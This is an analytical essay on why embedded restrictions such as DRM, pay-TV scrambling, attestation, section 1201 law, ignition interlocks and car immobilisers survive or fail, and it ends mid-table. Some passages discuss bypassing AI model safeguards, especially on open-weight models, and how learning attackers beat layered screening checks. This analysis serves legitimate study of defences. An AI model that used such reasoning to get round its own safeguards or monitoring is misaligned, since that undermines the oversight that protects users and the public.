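# What predicts whether restrictions built into technology survive attempts to get around them

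## What an embedded restriction is and what counts as survival

Manufacturers and software developers often build limits on use into their products. A games console runs only games its maker has approved, a truck loses power when its emissions fluid runs out, and an AI model declines certain requests. Some of these limits have held for decades. Others failed within days of release, and makers have removed a fair number because customers hated them.

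Record labels sold music CDs with copy protection meant to stop computers from copying the songs, but it failed quickly. Kutiš (2012), in *Digital Rights Management Systems and Digital Piracy*, notes that users could defeat the simplest schemes in seconds with primitive methods, and that the more complex ones usually held for weeks and rarely for months.

The scrambling of satellite television did better. From the late 1980s pay-TV operators scrambled their broadcasts so that only a set-top box with a subscriber's smartcard would show a clear picture. In 1995 Markus Kuhn, a researcher, recovered the picture from the scrambled signal alone, but he needed a university supercomputer to do it in real time. By 2000 a PC could do it. The main operators in developed countries moved to digital systems in the early 2000s, and Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Copyright and DRM* (2020) concludes that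 the old scrambling had lasted "(just) long enough".

Both are examples of digital rights management, or DRM, the technology that limits copying or use of films, music, books and games. DRM is one kind of embedded restriction, which is a limit on use that a product's hardware, software or service enforces without relying on the user's choice to obey. Bill Gates appealed to conscience in a 1976 open letter, complaining that fewer than 10% of microcomputer users had paid for Microsoft's BASIC. IBM had relied on copyright law alone since 1969, because it believed technical locks would burden customers and would not stop clever thieves. Neither approach embedded a restriction in the product. The dongle, a small device that some software firms later required customers to plug in before a program would run, is an embedded restriction.

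Circumvention means getting the restricted use anyway, by altering the product, deceiving it or using an unrestricted substitute. Lawyers use the word more narrowly and leave out substitutes, but any account of survival should include them, because a restriction can work as designed and still fail to prevent the use. For example, if one DNA supplier refuses a dangerous order, the customer may be able to buy the same sequence from a supplier that does not check.

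### Three ways a restriction ends

Someone may break the restriction. The breaks that matter most are class breaks, in which one successful attack works on every copy of a product with little extra effort. These were constant in early PC software. Anderson recalls that hobbyists competed to post unprotected versions of programs as soon as possible after launch, and that even paying customers often got these versions because they were easier to back up and often more reliable.

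Users may also leave for an unrestricted substitute while the lock stays intact. Kutiš retells a case from a 2009 report by Patricia Akester, a Cambridge researcher. A blind reader bought an electronic Bible from Amazon and found that the text-to-speech function did not work. Amazon gave no refunds on downloaded books, and the publisher sent the reader back to Amazon. The reader eventually found an illegal copy without the limit and left the lock on the purchased copy untouched. Users may also switch to a substitute that has restrictions too. American pay-TV peaked in 2008, at 75% of households, and then lost subscribers to Netflix, which has its own copy protection.

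The last way a restriction can end is withdrawal, when its maker or a government decides to drop it. Most makers of mass-market software dropped copy protection around the end of the 1980s. Dongles interfered with one another, protection schemes obstructed backups, and antivirus programs later treated the schemes as suspicious. Some copying even led to sales, since people who liked a pirated tool often bought it. Prices also fell, which left less reason to copy. Borland sold its Turbo Pascal compiler for $49.95 when a typical compiler cost about $500. Two decades later the industry regained control by selling subscriptions to software that runs partly on the maker's servers.

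It matters which ending took place because the remedies differ. A stronger lock helps against a break but not against withdrawal, which it may hasten if it is also more annoying. In practice the endings overlap. Anderson's list of the software makers' reasons includes both the nuisance to customers and the near certainty that somebody would defeat the protection for the intellectual challenge, so calling this episode a withdrawal rather than a break takes some judgement.

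### Measuring survival

A restriction survives if, for as long as its makers need it, it stops most of the use they built it to stop. There are at least four ways to check this, and they can give different results for the same product.

Time to the first break is the easiest measure of survival to find, because people who break a restriction tend to announce it, but it is also the least informative. For example, one early attack on pay-TV required viewers to connect a PC to the set-top box through a special adapter. Few bothered, and the industry regarded the attack as a minor nuisance.

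The share of units circumvented is closer to what a maker cares about, at least for devices that someone has to alter one at a time. For anything that can be copied, it is very misleading. If one person in a million extracts the songs from a protected CD and posts them, the share of discs circumvented is negligible, but everyone can get the music. For songs, films and software, a better measure is the share of the restricted use that happens despite the restriction, though this is much harder to observe.

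Per-device cost is the cost of circumventing the restriction on each additional copy once a method exists. It excludes the cost of finding the method. If the method costs F to develop and each copy costs c to circumvent, then n copies cost F/n + c apiece. Chris Cary, a British pirate, paid a Canadian company $105,000 to reverse engineer the smartcards of Sky, the main UK satellite broadcaster. Spread over 10,000 forged cards, that would be $10.50 a card, and over 100,000 it would be $1.05. As n grows, F/n approaches zero and the total cost per copy approaches c. A class break is the case where c is close to zero. If each copy needs a mechanic's time, c stays high however widely the method is known.

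Whether a restriction survived also depends on how long its maker needed it to last. A broadcaster selling a boxing match needs it to last one evening. Pay-TV scrambling had to last until digital equipment was cheap enough to replace it. A restriction meant to keep people from making a weapon has to last indefinitely.

Different measures of survival can give very different results, as pay-TV in the 1990s shows. Pirates cloned each new smartcard within months, so every card failed when measured by time to first break. Yet in the middle of 1995, with pirate cards on sale by mail order across Europe, Sky was losing only about 5% of its revenue to them. This figure covers one company at one time, and lost revenue is only a rough guide to the number of pirate viewers, since some would never have subscribed. Still, the operators stayed in business, and the scrambling itself held up until it was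 replaced. Ranking restrictions by time to first break would therefore wrongly put pay-TV near the bottom, next to the music CDs.

The word "most" in the definition suits commercial restrictions better than safety restrictions. A broadcaster can tolerate a leak of 5%. If a supplier filled one in twenty orders for the DNA of a dangerous pathogen, its restriction would still meet the definition of survival, but the restriction's usefulness would depend on how much harm a single success could do.

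### Six factors that might explain survival

The directions given here are expectations, and the evidence may not bear all of them out.

1. Users' incentive to circumvent is what they gain from the restricted use, plus relief from whatever trouble the restriction causes them. The larger the incentive, the sooner a restriction should fail. Hobbyists complicate this, since some of them break protection for sport.
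2. Update control is the maker's ability to change or repair the restriction after the product is sold. More of it should lengthen survival, because a break then lasts only until the next repair. The developer of a hosted AI model, which users reach over the internet while the developer keeps the files, has nearly complete update control. The developer of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, has none over the copies already downloaded.
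3. Tamper resistance is design that makes physical or software alteration difficult, detectable or destructive. It should delay the first break and raise its price. Pay-TV operators eventually built secret algorithms into the smartcard's processor, and by Anderson's account only a handful of laboratories could then attack the cards. After a class break, tamper resistance should count for much less.
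4. Legal backing covers laws that require the restriction, and laws that punish circumvention and the sale of tools for it, as courts and governments actually enforce them. It should lengthen survival, probably more by keeping tools out of ordinary shops than by frightening individual users.
5. Supplier concentration is how few firms provide the product, and so how few must apply the restriction for it to cover the market. Higher concentration should lengthen survival. Where there are many suppliers, each can win customers by being lax, as when every maker of DVD players wanted to sell the second most insecure player on the market.
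6. Error rates concern mainly false positives, the legitimate uses that a restriction blocks by mistake. A high rate should shorten survival, both by pushing the maker towards withdrawal and by giving honest customers a reason to circumvent. Coldplay's album *X&Y* came on a protected CD that would not play in some car stereos, DVD players and games consoles, and Kutiš reports that buyers began looking for a way round the protection immediately.

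These factors are correlated, so it is hard to attribute a restriction's survival to any one of them. Tamper resistance tends to come with false positives. Kutiš argues that legitimate users suffer whenever makers tighten protection. Update control and supplier concentration also often occur together, because a firm that runs its product as an online service usually controls both the updates and the supply.

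### Firmware and attestation

Makers trying to increase update control or tamper resistance often put restrictions in a device's firmware, the low-level software that runs its hardware. Firmware starts before anything else when the device switches on, so whoever controls it controls what may run afterwards. A games console's firmware typically checks each program for the maker's digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and will not load a program that lacks one. It checks new firmware in the same way, so the maker keeps update control.

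Attestation is a cryptographically signed report that a device uses to prove what hardware or software it is running. In a typical design, the factory stores a secret key inside a chip. As the device starts, the chip records a fingerprint, a short number that changes if anyone alters the software, for each piece of software that loads. A remote server sends the device a random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprints and returns them. The server compares the fingerprints with a list of approved ones before it provides any service. The random number prevents anyone from replaying an old report from before an alteration.

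A valid report identifies the software but doesn't show that it is free of flaws, and anyone who extracts the key can sign false reports. The scheme has also been hard to get adopted. In the early 2000s, Microsoft, Intel and other large firms formed the Trusted Computing Group to build DRM properly into the PC. Anderson writes that the attempt failed for business and technical reasons, though it led to the security chips, called trusted platform modules, that help computers check their own software at start-up.

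### Anti-circumvention law

Unlike ordinary copyright law, which punishes copying, anti-circumvention law punishes breaking a digital lock, whether or not any illegal copying follows. Film and music companies lobbied for it in the 1990s, and two World Intellectual Property Organization treaties committed their members to it in 1996. The United States enacted its version in 1998 as section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. The text of that section appears in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*. The European Union followed with a directive in 2001.

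Section 1201 bans circumventing a technological measure that controls access to a copyrighted work, which includes descrambling, decrypting, bypassing, removing or deactivating the measure without the copyright owner's authority. Even a weak measure qualifies if, in its ordinary operation, a user needs information or a process authorised by the owner to gain access. The section also forbids anyone to make, import, sell or otherwise traffic in a product or service if its primary purpose is circumvention, if it has little other commercial use, or if the seller markets it for circumvention. For measures that limit copying rather than access, the statute bans the tools but not the act of circumvention.

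An injured party can sue for actual damages or for statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per act or device. Wilful violation for profit is a crime punishable by up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $500,000 for a first offence, and these limits double for later offences.

Because modern devices run on copyrighted software, the law reaches well beyond films and music. Anderson notes that companies have used it to stop people from refilling printer cartridges and repairing broken devices. Congress foresaw some of the trouble and wrote permanent exceptions into the statute for security testing, encryption research and making programs work together, among others. It also set up what the final rule in the Federal Register (2024) calls a "fail-safe" mechanism, which lets the Librarian of Congress exempt particular classes of works every three years on the Copyright Office's recommendation.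 Petitioners have to show that the ban is harming lawful uses, or probably will within three years. An exemption lasts until the next round.

The 2024 round renewed every exemption for which anyone had filed a renewal petition. It also rejected a proposed exemption for "trustworthiness" research on AI systems, as IPWatchdog reported in *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). In the round now under way, the Office intends to recommend renewing every existing exemption except the one for repairing medical devices, which opponents persuaded it to reopen, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The first comments on the contested and new proposals are due on 7 December 2026. Two manufacturers' associations had already challenged the medical device exemption in court, in the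 case summarised in the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Medical Imaging & Technology Alliance v. Library of Congress* (2026). They lost on appeal in September, when the judges found it reasonable to treat such repair access as likely fair use, as Mealey's reported in *D.C. Circuit Affirms Medical Device Repair Exemption For DMCA* (2026).

The exemptions lift the ban on circumvention but not the ban on circumvention tools, a limit that the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2026) attributes to the statute. A repairer may therefore be allowed to open a lock, while a shop that sold a tool designed for the job would still be breaking the law.

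Section 1201 does almost nothing to make firms install restrictions. Manufacturers need not design their products to respond to any particular protection measure. The main exception is analogue video recorders, which had to include a specified copy-control technology.

Few lawsuits enforce the ban on the act of circumvention. Weinberg (2026), in *Unbalanced Interests*, found only 12 suits filed between October 2021 and October 2024 with a meaningful connection to the ban. A single maker of high-end design software filed five of them, and all 12 also included ordinary copyright claims. Over roughly the same period, 96 organisations and individuals submitted more than 1,000 pages to the exemption process. Weinberg concludes that the ban on the act is close to redundant. That may be right for litigation, but the count excludes suits that rest only on the ban on tools, and it doesn't include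 people whom the law deterred from trying.

Legal backing for a restriction also stops at national borders. Pirates sold forged Sky cards from Ireland for years because counterfeit cards were not yet illegal there. The industry had to lobby for years to get a European law that overrode Irish law.

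## What economic and security theory predicts

In 2002, four Microsoft engineers made the best-known argument that copy protection must fail. In *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, Biddle, England and colleagues used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share digital files, from swapping discs by hand to file-sharing networks. They argued from three premises.

One is that any work sold to a mass market will reach at least a few people in a form they can copy. Most buyers may be unable to break the protection, but a film that goes to millions of anonymous customers will reach some experts, and copies may also leak before the publisher applies any protection. When the paper appeared, a video-capture card costing about $100 could record whatever a pay-TV subscriber could watch.

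The other premises are that people copy works when they can and when the works interest them, and that fast connections link these people. If all the premises hold, a single unprotected copy is enough to supply everyone. *DarkNet*, a November 2002 commentary from Princeton CITP, called this the "break once, infringe anywhere" model. It added that independent security experts had agreed on the point for several years, and that the paper it discussed drew attention partly because its authors worked for a company that had backed DRM.

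Biddle and colleagues argued that how well DRM works depends on how fast copies spread. Even sophisticated DRM would be useless if copies reached everyone instantly, they wrote, while even DRM that falls to a class break would work very well if people could share only within small, isolated groups of friends. Most real cases lie between these extremes. In 2002 songs were easy to share, but film files were so large that most people preferred to pay a few dollars for a rental. Lawsuits could also slow copying. They had effectively closed Napster, a file-sharing service whose central index made it an easy target. Gnutella had no central index, but a tiny fraction of its users supplied most of the files, so rights holders could do a lot of damage to the network by suing a few people.

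The paper's advice to business follows from the fact that sellers compete with free copies. A protected song costs money and does less than the free version, since the buyer can't move it freely between devices. Stronger protection widens that gap. The engineers therefore thought a seller would probably earn more from unprotected files and should compete on convenience and price. They made an exception for sales to companies, which mostly try to stay within the law.

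Online music soon went the way they expected. EFF, a digital rights group that campaigns against DRM, wrote that 2008 might be remembered as the year online music went DRM-free. In its review of 2006, it had already declared the three premises "vividly, indisputably, true". But a DRM opponent's selection of the year's best stories is not a neutral test, and EFF acknowledged in its 2008 review that other industries were still attached to DRM.

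### Devices and hosted services

The argument is about content that people can copy. Biddle and colleagues set aside military, industrial and personal secrets, which few people receive. They also noted that copying physical objects is rarely worthwhile on a small scale, and that police and courts can stop it on a large scale. The argument still applies partly to restrictions on physical devices. An owner who wants to remove a truck's emissions limiter has to get that particular truck altered, but the software for altering it can spread as easily as a song.

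With a hosted service, the user never holds the thing that the restriction protects. Schneier and Shostack (1999) explained why this matters in a study of smartcards, *Breaking Up Is Hard To Do*. If a prepaid phone card stores its own balance, the phone company relies on a number in a chip that the customer carries and would gain by changing. Customers can take such cards to a laboratory and experiment on them freely, destroying as many as they need to learn how they work. If the card instead holds only an account number and the company keeps the balance in its own database, thieves may still guess or steal account numbers, but altering the chip will not raise the balance.

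Schneier and Shostack preferred the second design because it makes a whole class of attacks pointless. Tamper resistance only makes particular attacks harder, and they thought it more likely to fail through a mistake in design or manufacture. Two decades later, after hackers reported obtaining secret keys from a games console, Schneier wrote in *Hacking the Sony Playstation 5* (2021) that the lessons were general and still applied.

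A hosted AI model resembles the card with only an account number. Users can try to talk it out of a refusal, but they can't access its files. An open-weight model is more like the song, because people can copy it. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, reporting tests by the British AI Security Institute, noted that the safeguards on such models are easy to bypass because no one controls access. The institute found that open models were only four to seven months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities, so the models people can copy have fairly recent abilities.

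### Class breaks and costs that grow with each device

An attacker's physical possession of a device weakens a restriction less if defeating one device doesn't help defeat the next. Schneier (2016) illustrated this with door locks in *Class Breaks*. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and each lock must be picked separately. An electronic hotel lock may have a design flaw that lets an attacker make a key card for every door. Once the attacker publishes software that does this, people with no skill can do it too.

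Insurers distinguish between independent and correlated risks. Burglaries hit a few houses in a neighbourhood each year, whereas a flood hits all of them or none. A class break is like a flood in that it affects every system with the same weakness, but attackers also search for that weakness and keep using it until someone repairs it.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, classifies attacks by how their cost grows with the number of targets, developing a distinction from *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*. An attack is scalable if doubling the number of targets adds very little to the total cost, and not scalable if the cost rises in step with the number of targets. Herley argues that most kinds of attack are not scalable, although the ones that most people see, such as scam emails, are. Attacks that need physical proximity or separate effort for each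 target are not scalable.

Rohlf (2024) applied the same idea to proposals to build export-control limits into AI chips, arguing that designers should make the cost of an attack rise at least in proportion to the number of chips. A design fails this test if every chip shares a programming flaw, because one cheap attack then defeats them all. A design that gives each chip a unique secret key, derived from tiny variations in the chip's manufacture, comes closer to passing because an attacker would have to extract the keys one at a time with custom hardware.

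### When a break is worth its cost

A simple model brings these points together. It keeps F, the fixed cost of the first break, and c, the per-device cost, and adds two quantities:

- gᵢ is user i's incentive to circumvent, in dollars.
- e is the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size.

User i wants the tool only if gᵢ − c − e is positive. The tool is worth making when

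Σ (gᵢ − c − e) > F,

where the sum runs over the users who want it.

Research on computer crime uses similar formulas. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, value an attack at the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. *On the Economics of Ransomware* (2017) also separates a fixed development cost from a unit cost of attack effort. In *Strategic Remote Attestation* (2021), a model of attacks on internet-connected devices, the attacker pays the cost of developing an exploit only once for each class of device. The main change needed for embedded restrictions is to treat the device owners as willing customers, whom the toolmaker doesn't have to trick or hide from.

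Suppose that 100,000 people would each gain $40 from a restricted use, that the first break costs $1 million, and that nobody faces a penalty. If the tool then costs $5 per device, each user is $35 better off, and their combined gain of $3.5 million more than covers the cost of the first break. If it costs between $30 and $40 per device, people would still want it, but their combined gain would be less than $1 million. At $60 per device, nobody would buy it, however cheap the first break was.

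In this example everyone gains the same amount, which is rarely true in practice. If 1,000 of the 100,000 people gain $2,000 each instead of $40, a cost of $60 per device still deters the other 99,000. But the 1,000 are each $1,940 better off, or $1.94 million in total, so breaking the restriction is worthwhile again. A per-device cost that stops ordinary users may do little to stop a small group with much more to gain. This matters much more for a restriction on weapons than for one on games.

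False positives and other nuisances to honest customers can also create a market for a removal tool, which the restriction's intended targets then use as well. Suppose the restriction causes $10 of annoyance to each of a million owners who have no interest in the forbidden use. If removing it costs $5 per device, these owners would gain a total of $5 million, more than the $3.5 million that the 100,000 intended targets would gain.

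A rarely enforced law may add little to the penalty term. In the original example, a 1% chance of paying $2,500, the US maximum in statutory damages for each act of circumvention, gives an expected penalty of $25. That cuts each user's net gain to $10, and the total only just matches the $1 million. But Weinberg's count of 12 lawsuits in three years implies that the real chance for an ordinary user is far below 1%. Bans on tools instead raise F for a toolmaker who has to hide from the law and c for customers who can't find the tool in a shop.

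Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a profit. A seller who charges everyone the same price can't capture the full gain of the keenest buyers, and customers may copy a software tool instead of paying for it. Commercial pirates therefore need a larger margin than the formula implies. Hobbyists need a smaller one because they break protection for fun. Herley likewise applies the rule that expected gain must exceed cost only to attackers who want money.

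### Updates set a deadline

Update control limits how long a break stays useful. Suppose the $40 gain is spread evenly over a year and the maker's next repair disables the tool after T years. Each user then gains 40T − 5 dollars, assuming that everyone starts using the tool as soon as it exists and that a new break costs another $1 million.

| Time until repair | Gross gain per user | Gain after $5 per-device cost | Total for 100,000 users | Does a $1 million break pay? |
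|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 12 months | $40.00 | $35.00 | $3.5 million | Yes |
| 4.5 months | $15.00 | $10.00 | $1 million | Just breaks even |
| 3 months | $10.00 | $5.00 | $500,000 | No |
| 1 month | $3.33 | Below zero | None | Nobody buys |

A maker in this position can use a breakable lock as long as it makes a lasting repair roughly every four months. In practice, users take time to adopt a tool, which shortens its useful period further. But if the repair closes one flaw and leaves ten similar ones, the next break will cost much less than $1 million.

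Owners may not want an update that repairs a broken restriction, a problem that ordinary security updates don't have. Someone who has unlocked a device has good reason to refuse the update, so the maker needs a way to penalize refusal, such as cutting old versions off from an online service.

Restrictions built into hardware that cannot practically be repaired are the least likely to survive. Biddle and colleagues considered plans for sound and video cards with built-in detectors that would recognise marked, copyrighted works. They predicted that attackers would defeat such hardware within days, while customers would expect to keep it for years.

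AI is now lowering F. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reports that the cost, effort and expertise needed to find and exploit software flaws have fallen dramatically. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos Preview and called the model a major advance in exploit development. It can turn newly disclosed flaws into working exploits in hours instead of weeks, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Devices without a fix are therefore exposed almost at once.

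If F in the example fell from $1 million to $100,000, the break-even time would shrink from four and a half months to about eight weeks. Even if the first break were free, nobody would pay $5 for a tool that lasted less than six and a half weeks, because the gain over that time would be under $5. Per-device cost therefore still deters attackers when exploits are cheap, at least where that cost comes from physical work. Where it comes from adapting software to each target, AI may reduce it as well. Makers can use the same models to find flaws before they ship a product, which would push F back up, and it isn't clear which effect will be larger.

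Products with few users may also lose some protection. Carlini and colleagues point out that attacking an application with 10,000 users costs less than attacking one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times less, so attackers have mostly ignored the smaller one. As the fixed cost of an attack falls, attackers can recover it from fewer users.

### Long periods, many suppliers and rare misuse

A restriction that is unlikely to fail in any given year can still be likely to fail over several decades. If it has a 5% chance of failing each year, its chance of lasting 50 years is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, and it is more likely than not to fail by the end of year 14. To have a 90% chance of lasting 50 years, it would need a yearly failure rate of about 0.2%.

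That calculation assumes the same risk every year and for every restriction. Suppose instead that half of all restrictions have a 1% yearly risk and half have a 9% risk. The average risk at the start is still 5%, but about 31% of restrictions last 50 years, nearly all of them from the lower-risk half. A long record is therefore some evidence that a restriction has a low yearly risk, though weaker evidence if the attackers' tools have recently changed.

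A restriction also becomes easier to evade as the number of suppliers grows, because a customer refused by one can try another. If ten DNA manufacturers each refuse a bad order 90% of the time, and their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten refuse it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. A customer who tries all ten would therefore succeed about 65% of the time. For all ten to refuse with 90% probability, each would have to refuse about 99% of bad orders.

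*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2026) gives a more general formula for attacks on computer systems. If an attempt must pass k independent checks and passes each with probability p, the chance that at least one of m independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − pᵏ)ᵐ. In the example of the ten suppliers, each supplier is one attempt with one check, so k = 1, p = 0.1 and m = 10. Adding a second, equally good check at every supplier cuts the customer's chance of success from 65% to about 10%.

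Both results assume independence, which helps the customer when it is between suppliers but helps the supplier when it is between checks. If all ten suppliers ran identical screening software, they would refuse and accept the same orders, so the chance of being refused by all of them would stay at 90% and the customer would gain nothing by shopping around. If both checks at one supplier missed the same orders, the second check would add nothing.

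Lohn also considers attackers who learn, so that a check, once beaten, stays beaten. An attacker who doesn't learn would need about 10 billion attempts on average to get past ten independent checks that each fail 10% of the time, but a learning attacker would get through after about 90 failures. The defender then has to notice the attempts and repair the checks before the attacker finishes. In one example, 100,000 attackers face 15 checks that each take about 20 attempts to beat. If the defender has a 5% chance of detecting each attempt, the probability that any attacker gets past all 15 checks stays below 5%. This estimate assumes that the defender repairs every broken check after detecting an attacker, which is much easier for the operator of a hosted service than for the maker of a device already in a customer's home.

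Checks must also let legitimate users through, which is hard when misuse is rare. If 100 out of 10 million requests are bad, a screen with a 1% false-positive rate will wrongly flag about 100,000 good ones. Even if it catches every bad request, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for each true one. If a reviewer spent five minutes on each alarm, finding one bad request would take more than 80 hours on average.

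Herley applies this arithmetic to criminals, who waste effort on unprofitable victims when profitable ones are rare. The paper compares their task with breast screening, citing mammograms that catch about 94% of cancers and wrongly flag about 6.5% of healthy women. A test of that quality, applied to misuse at one in 100,000, would produce nearly 7,000 false alarms per true one. A second independent check on the flagged requests, also with a 1% false-positive rate, would cut the 1,000 false alarms to about ten. But if each check caught only 90% of bad requests, requiring both to flag a request would let 19% of them through.

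### Predictions that the evidence can test

1. For content that anyone can copy, any benefit of tamper resistance to sales should come mostly before the first break. If protected works went on earning much more than comparable unprotected ones long after free copies appeared, the argument of Biddle and colleagues would be in trouble.
2. Where every device needs separate physical work, a restriction should outlast the publication of a method for defeating it. Circumvention should be most common among people with the most to gain, and it should fall as the per-device cost rises.
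3. Restrictions that a provider enforces on its own servers should last longer than similar ones inside devices that users own.
4. Update control should help most when repairs arrive before a break has paid for itself and owners lose something by refusing them. A maker that can send updates but seldom does should fare little better than one that can't.
5. Laws against using circumvention tools should make little difference unless users run a real risk of punishment.
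6. More independent suppliers should mean more leakage, even if no individual supplier becomes less careful.
7. Screening for very rare misuse should be especially prone to withdrawal, or to circumvention by annoyed legitimate users, unless its false-positive rate is tiny or a cheap second check clears most of the alarms.

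## Trials and statistical studies: breath-test ignition locks, car immobilisers and PC games

It is hard to measure a restriction's effect by comparing products with and without it, because makers put their best locks on whatever people most want to steal or copy, and a drunk driver who agrees to a breath-test lock may already have decided to drink less. The most trustworthy evidence comes from cases where chance, or something close to it, decided who got the restriction or how long it lasted. Maryland twice assigned breath-test locks at random to drivers with repeated alcohol offences. A European law required immobilisers in all new cars from a fixed date, regardless of each model's risk of theft. How soon someone broke a PC game's protection seems to have depended a lot on luck.

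### Breath-test ignition locks

An alcohol ignition interlock is a breath analyser connected to a car's ignition. The driver blows into it before starting the engine, and the car won't start if the result is above a preset limit, typically a blood alcohol level of 0.025%. The driver must also repeat the test at intervals on the road. A data logger records failed tests and attempts to bypass the device. American states mainly impose interlocks on people convicted of drunk driving. Many repeat offenders are dependent on alcohol, so they have a strong incentive to get round the restriction, and they can do it by driving another car.

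Beck, Rauch and colleagues (1999) reported the first randomised trial, conducted in Maryland, in *Effects of Ignition Interlock License Restrictions on Drivers With Multiple Alcohol Offenses*. It covered 1,387 drivers who had at least two alcohol violations in five years, or three in ten, and whom a medical board had recommended for a new licence. The state assigned 698 of them to a one-year interlock restriction. The other 689 got the usual conditions, which in most cases meant reporting regularly to a probation monitor. In the first year, 17 drivers in the interlock group (2.4%) committed an alcohol violation, against 46 (6.7%) in the control group, a 64% lower risk (95% confidence interval 37% to 79%). For about every 24 drivers assigned to the programme, one fewer committed a violation that year.

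The 64% figure is for the whole programme, not the device alone. The researchers counted all drivers in the group they were randomly assigned to, including the 23% who had no car and signed a promise to drive only cars with an interlock, and the 14% who never complied and stayed suspended. This keeps the comparison fair, since the people who fitted a device were probably not typical, but it leaves the effect of the device unknown. Ten of the 17 drivers who reoffended had fitted an interlock, but the researchers did not establish whether these ten had driven another car or defeated the lock.

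Recorded violations are also a crude measure of drunk driving. Beck and colleagues cite estimates that a person would have to drive drunk at least 200 times to be arrested once. If drivers with a restricted licence took more care to avoid the police, recorded violations would have fallen more than drunk driving did.

The benefit seemed to disappear when the restriction ended. In the second year, 3.5% of the remaining interlock group and 2.6% of the remaining control group committed a violation, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers* draws the usual conclusion from such results, that once the device comes off, the risk returns to that of offenders who never had one.

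But in this trial most of the change happened in the control group, whose rate fell from 6.7% to 2.6% without any interlocks. The second-year comparison also leaves out everyone who committed a violation in the first year. That removed 46 high-risk drivers from the control group and only 17 from the interlock group, so the two groups were no longer equally risky at the start of the second year. A fairer comparison includes every driver and covers both years. Over that period, 5.9% of the interlock group and 9.1% of the control group had at least one violation, a 36% lower risk with the interlock. The interlock prevented violations mostly in the first year, when these drivers were most likely to reoffend, and the trial provides little evidence about the effect of removing it.

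Rauch, Ahlin and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of administrative ignition interlock license restrictions*, reported a second Maryland trial with 1,927 drivers, a two-year restriction and two more years of follow-up. The risk of a violation was 36% lower during the restriction and 26% lower in the two years afterwards, though the second figure is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 44%. Rauch and colleagues suggest that two years of failed starts may have trained some drivers out of the habit of driving after drinking, but the trial did not test this.

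The effect during the restriction was much smaller than in the first trial, which Rauch and colleagues blame mainly on weaker enforcement. In the first trial, staff at the state's Motor Vehicle Administration watched the drivers closely and suspended those who broke the rules. By the second trial the staff had changed completely, and practically nobody monitored compliance. Drivers disconnected the device, refused tests on the road or repeatedly failed tests without penalty. At the end of the two years the agency sent them a letter of congratulation.

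If that explanation is right, it is good evidence that legal backing depends on enforcement. The devices recorded tampering, but this did little good when nobody acted on the records. This evidence is weaker than the trials' own results, because nobody assigned strict enforcement at random. The second trial also ran for longer, and 22% of its interlock group never complied, compared with 14% in the first. Chance may also explain part of the gap between the trials' results, since their confidence intervals (37% to 79%, and 13% to 53%) overlap.

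Most studies without random assignment have found that interlocks work while they are installed. A 2004 review for the Cochrane Collaboration, a network that assesses evidence on health and safety measures, covered 14 controlled trials. According to Rauch and colleagues, all 14 found less reoffending in the interlock group. But only one had assigned drivers at random, none showed a benefit after the interlocks were removed, and participation was low.

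Low participation is a serious problem for a restriction that people can decline. According to *Court Procedures for Handling Intoxicated Drivers*, fewer than 10% of offenders offered an interlock instead of a suspended licence chose it, and most apparently preferred to drive while suspended. By contrast, drivers in the interlock group of the second Maryland trial could not get a licence back without accepting the programme, and 78% accepted. In Florida, which made interlocks compulsory for some offenders in 2002, the share who fitted one was 93% or as low as 43%, depending on who counts as eligible. Many of the rest had not paid fines or child support and so never reached the point of needing an interlock.

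Newer studies compare American states with different laws. *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a 2025 review, cites a study that linked laws requiring interlocks for everyone convicted of drunk driving to 15% fewer alcohol-related deaths. Another linked such laws to 26% fewer drunk drivers in fatal crashes, compared with 9% for laws that cover only repeat offenders. States choose their own laws, so other road-safety measures may explain some of these differences. Still, deaths are much less likely than violations to go unrecorded, and these figures include crashes by offenders who switched to another car.

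### Engine immobilisers and the European mandate

Thieves could once start most cars without a key by hot-wiring them. An electronic engine immobiliser prevents this by stopping the engine from running unless a chip in the key sends the right code by radio. Unlike with an interlock or DRM, the owner wants this restriction to work. The people trying to defeat it are thieves, who usually have to act quickly.

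The European Union required immobilisers in all new passenger cars from October 1998. Manufacturers began fitting them earlier, and the share of new Dutch cars with one rose from about 20% in 1994 to 100% in 1998. In *The Engine Immobilizer*, van Ours and Vollaard (2013) treated this rapid spread as a natural experiment, in which outside events do roughly what a researcher would have done by random assignment. They used records of every car stolen in the Netherlands from 1995 to 2008 and followed 24 models, from the Renault Twingo to the Mercedes E-Class. Each model got the immobiliser as standard in a particular year between 1995 and 1998. They compared theft rates for cars of the same model built before and after that year, adjusting for the car's age, year of manufacture and year of theft.

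Their equation uses the natural logarithm of the theft rate, so the immobiliser's coefficient of −0.72 means a fall of 51% (e^−0.72 is about 0.49), not the 72% reported in the working paper. The 51% figure agrees with the raw averages of 3.89 thefts per 1,000 cars without the device and 1.87 with it.

Part of the gap arose because thieves turned to older cars, whose theft rate rose. Removing this effect leaves a coefficient of −0.46. The working paper reports that as a 46% reduction, but the exact conversion is 37%. The published version, *The engine immobiliser* (2015), gives 40%, which is the better figure to use. It implies that makers had to fit immobilisers to 34 cars to prevent one theft. At €50 per device, that is €1,700 per theft prevented, while the working paper's estimates of what a theft costs society range from €5,000 to €12,000.

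The average hides a large difference between cheap and expensive cars:

| Type of car | Coefficient | Equivalent change in theft rate |
|---|---:|---:|
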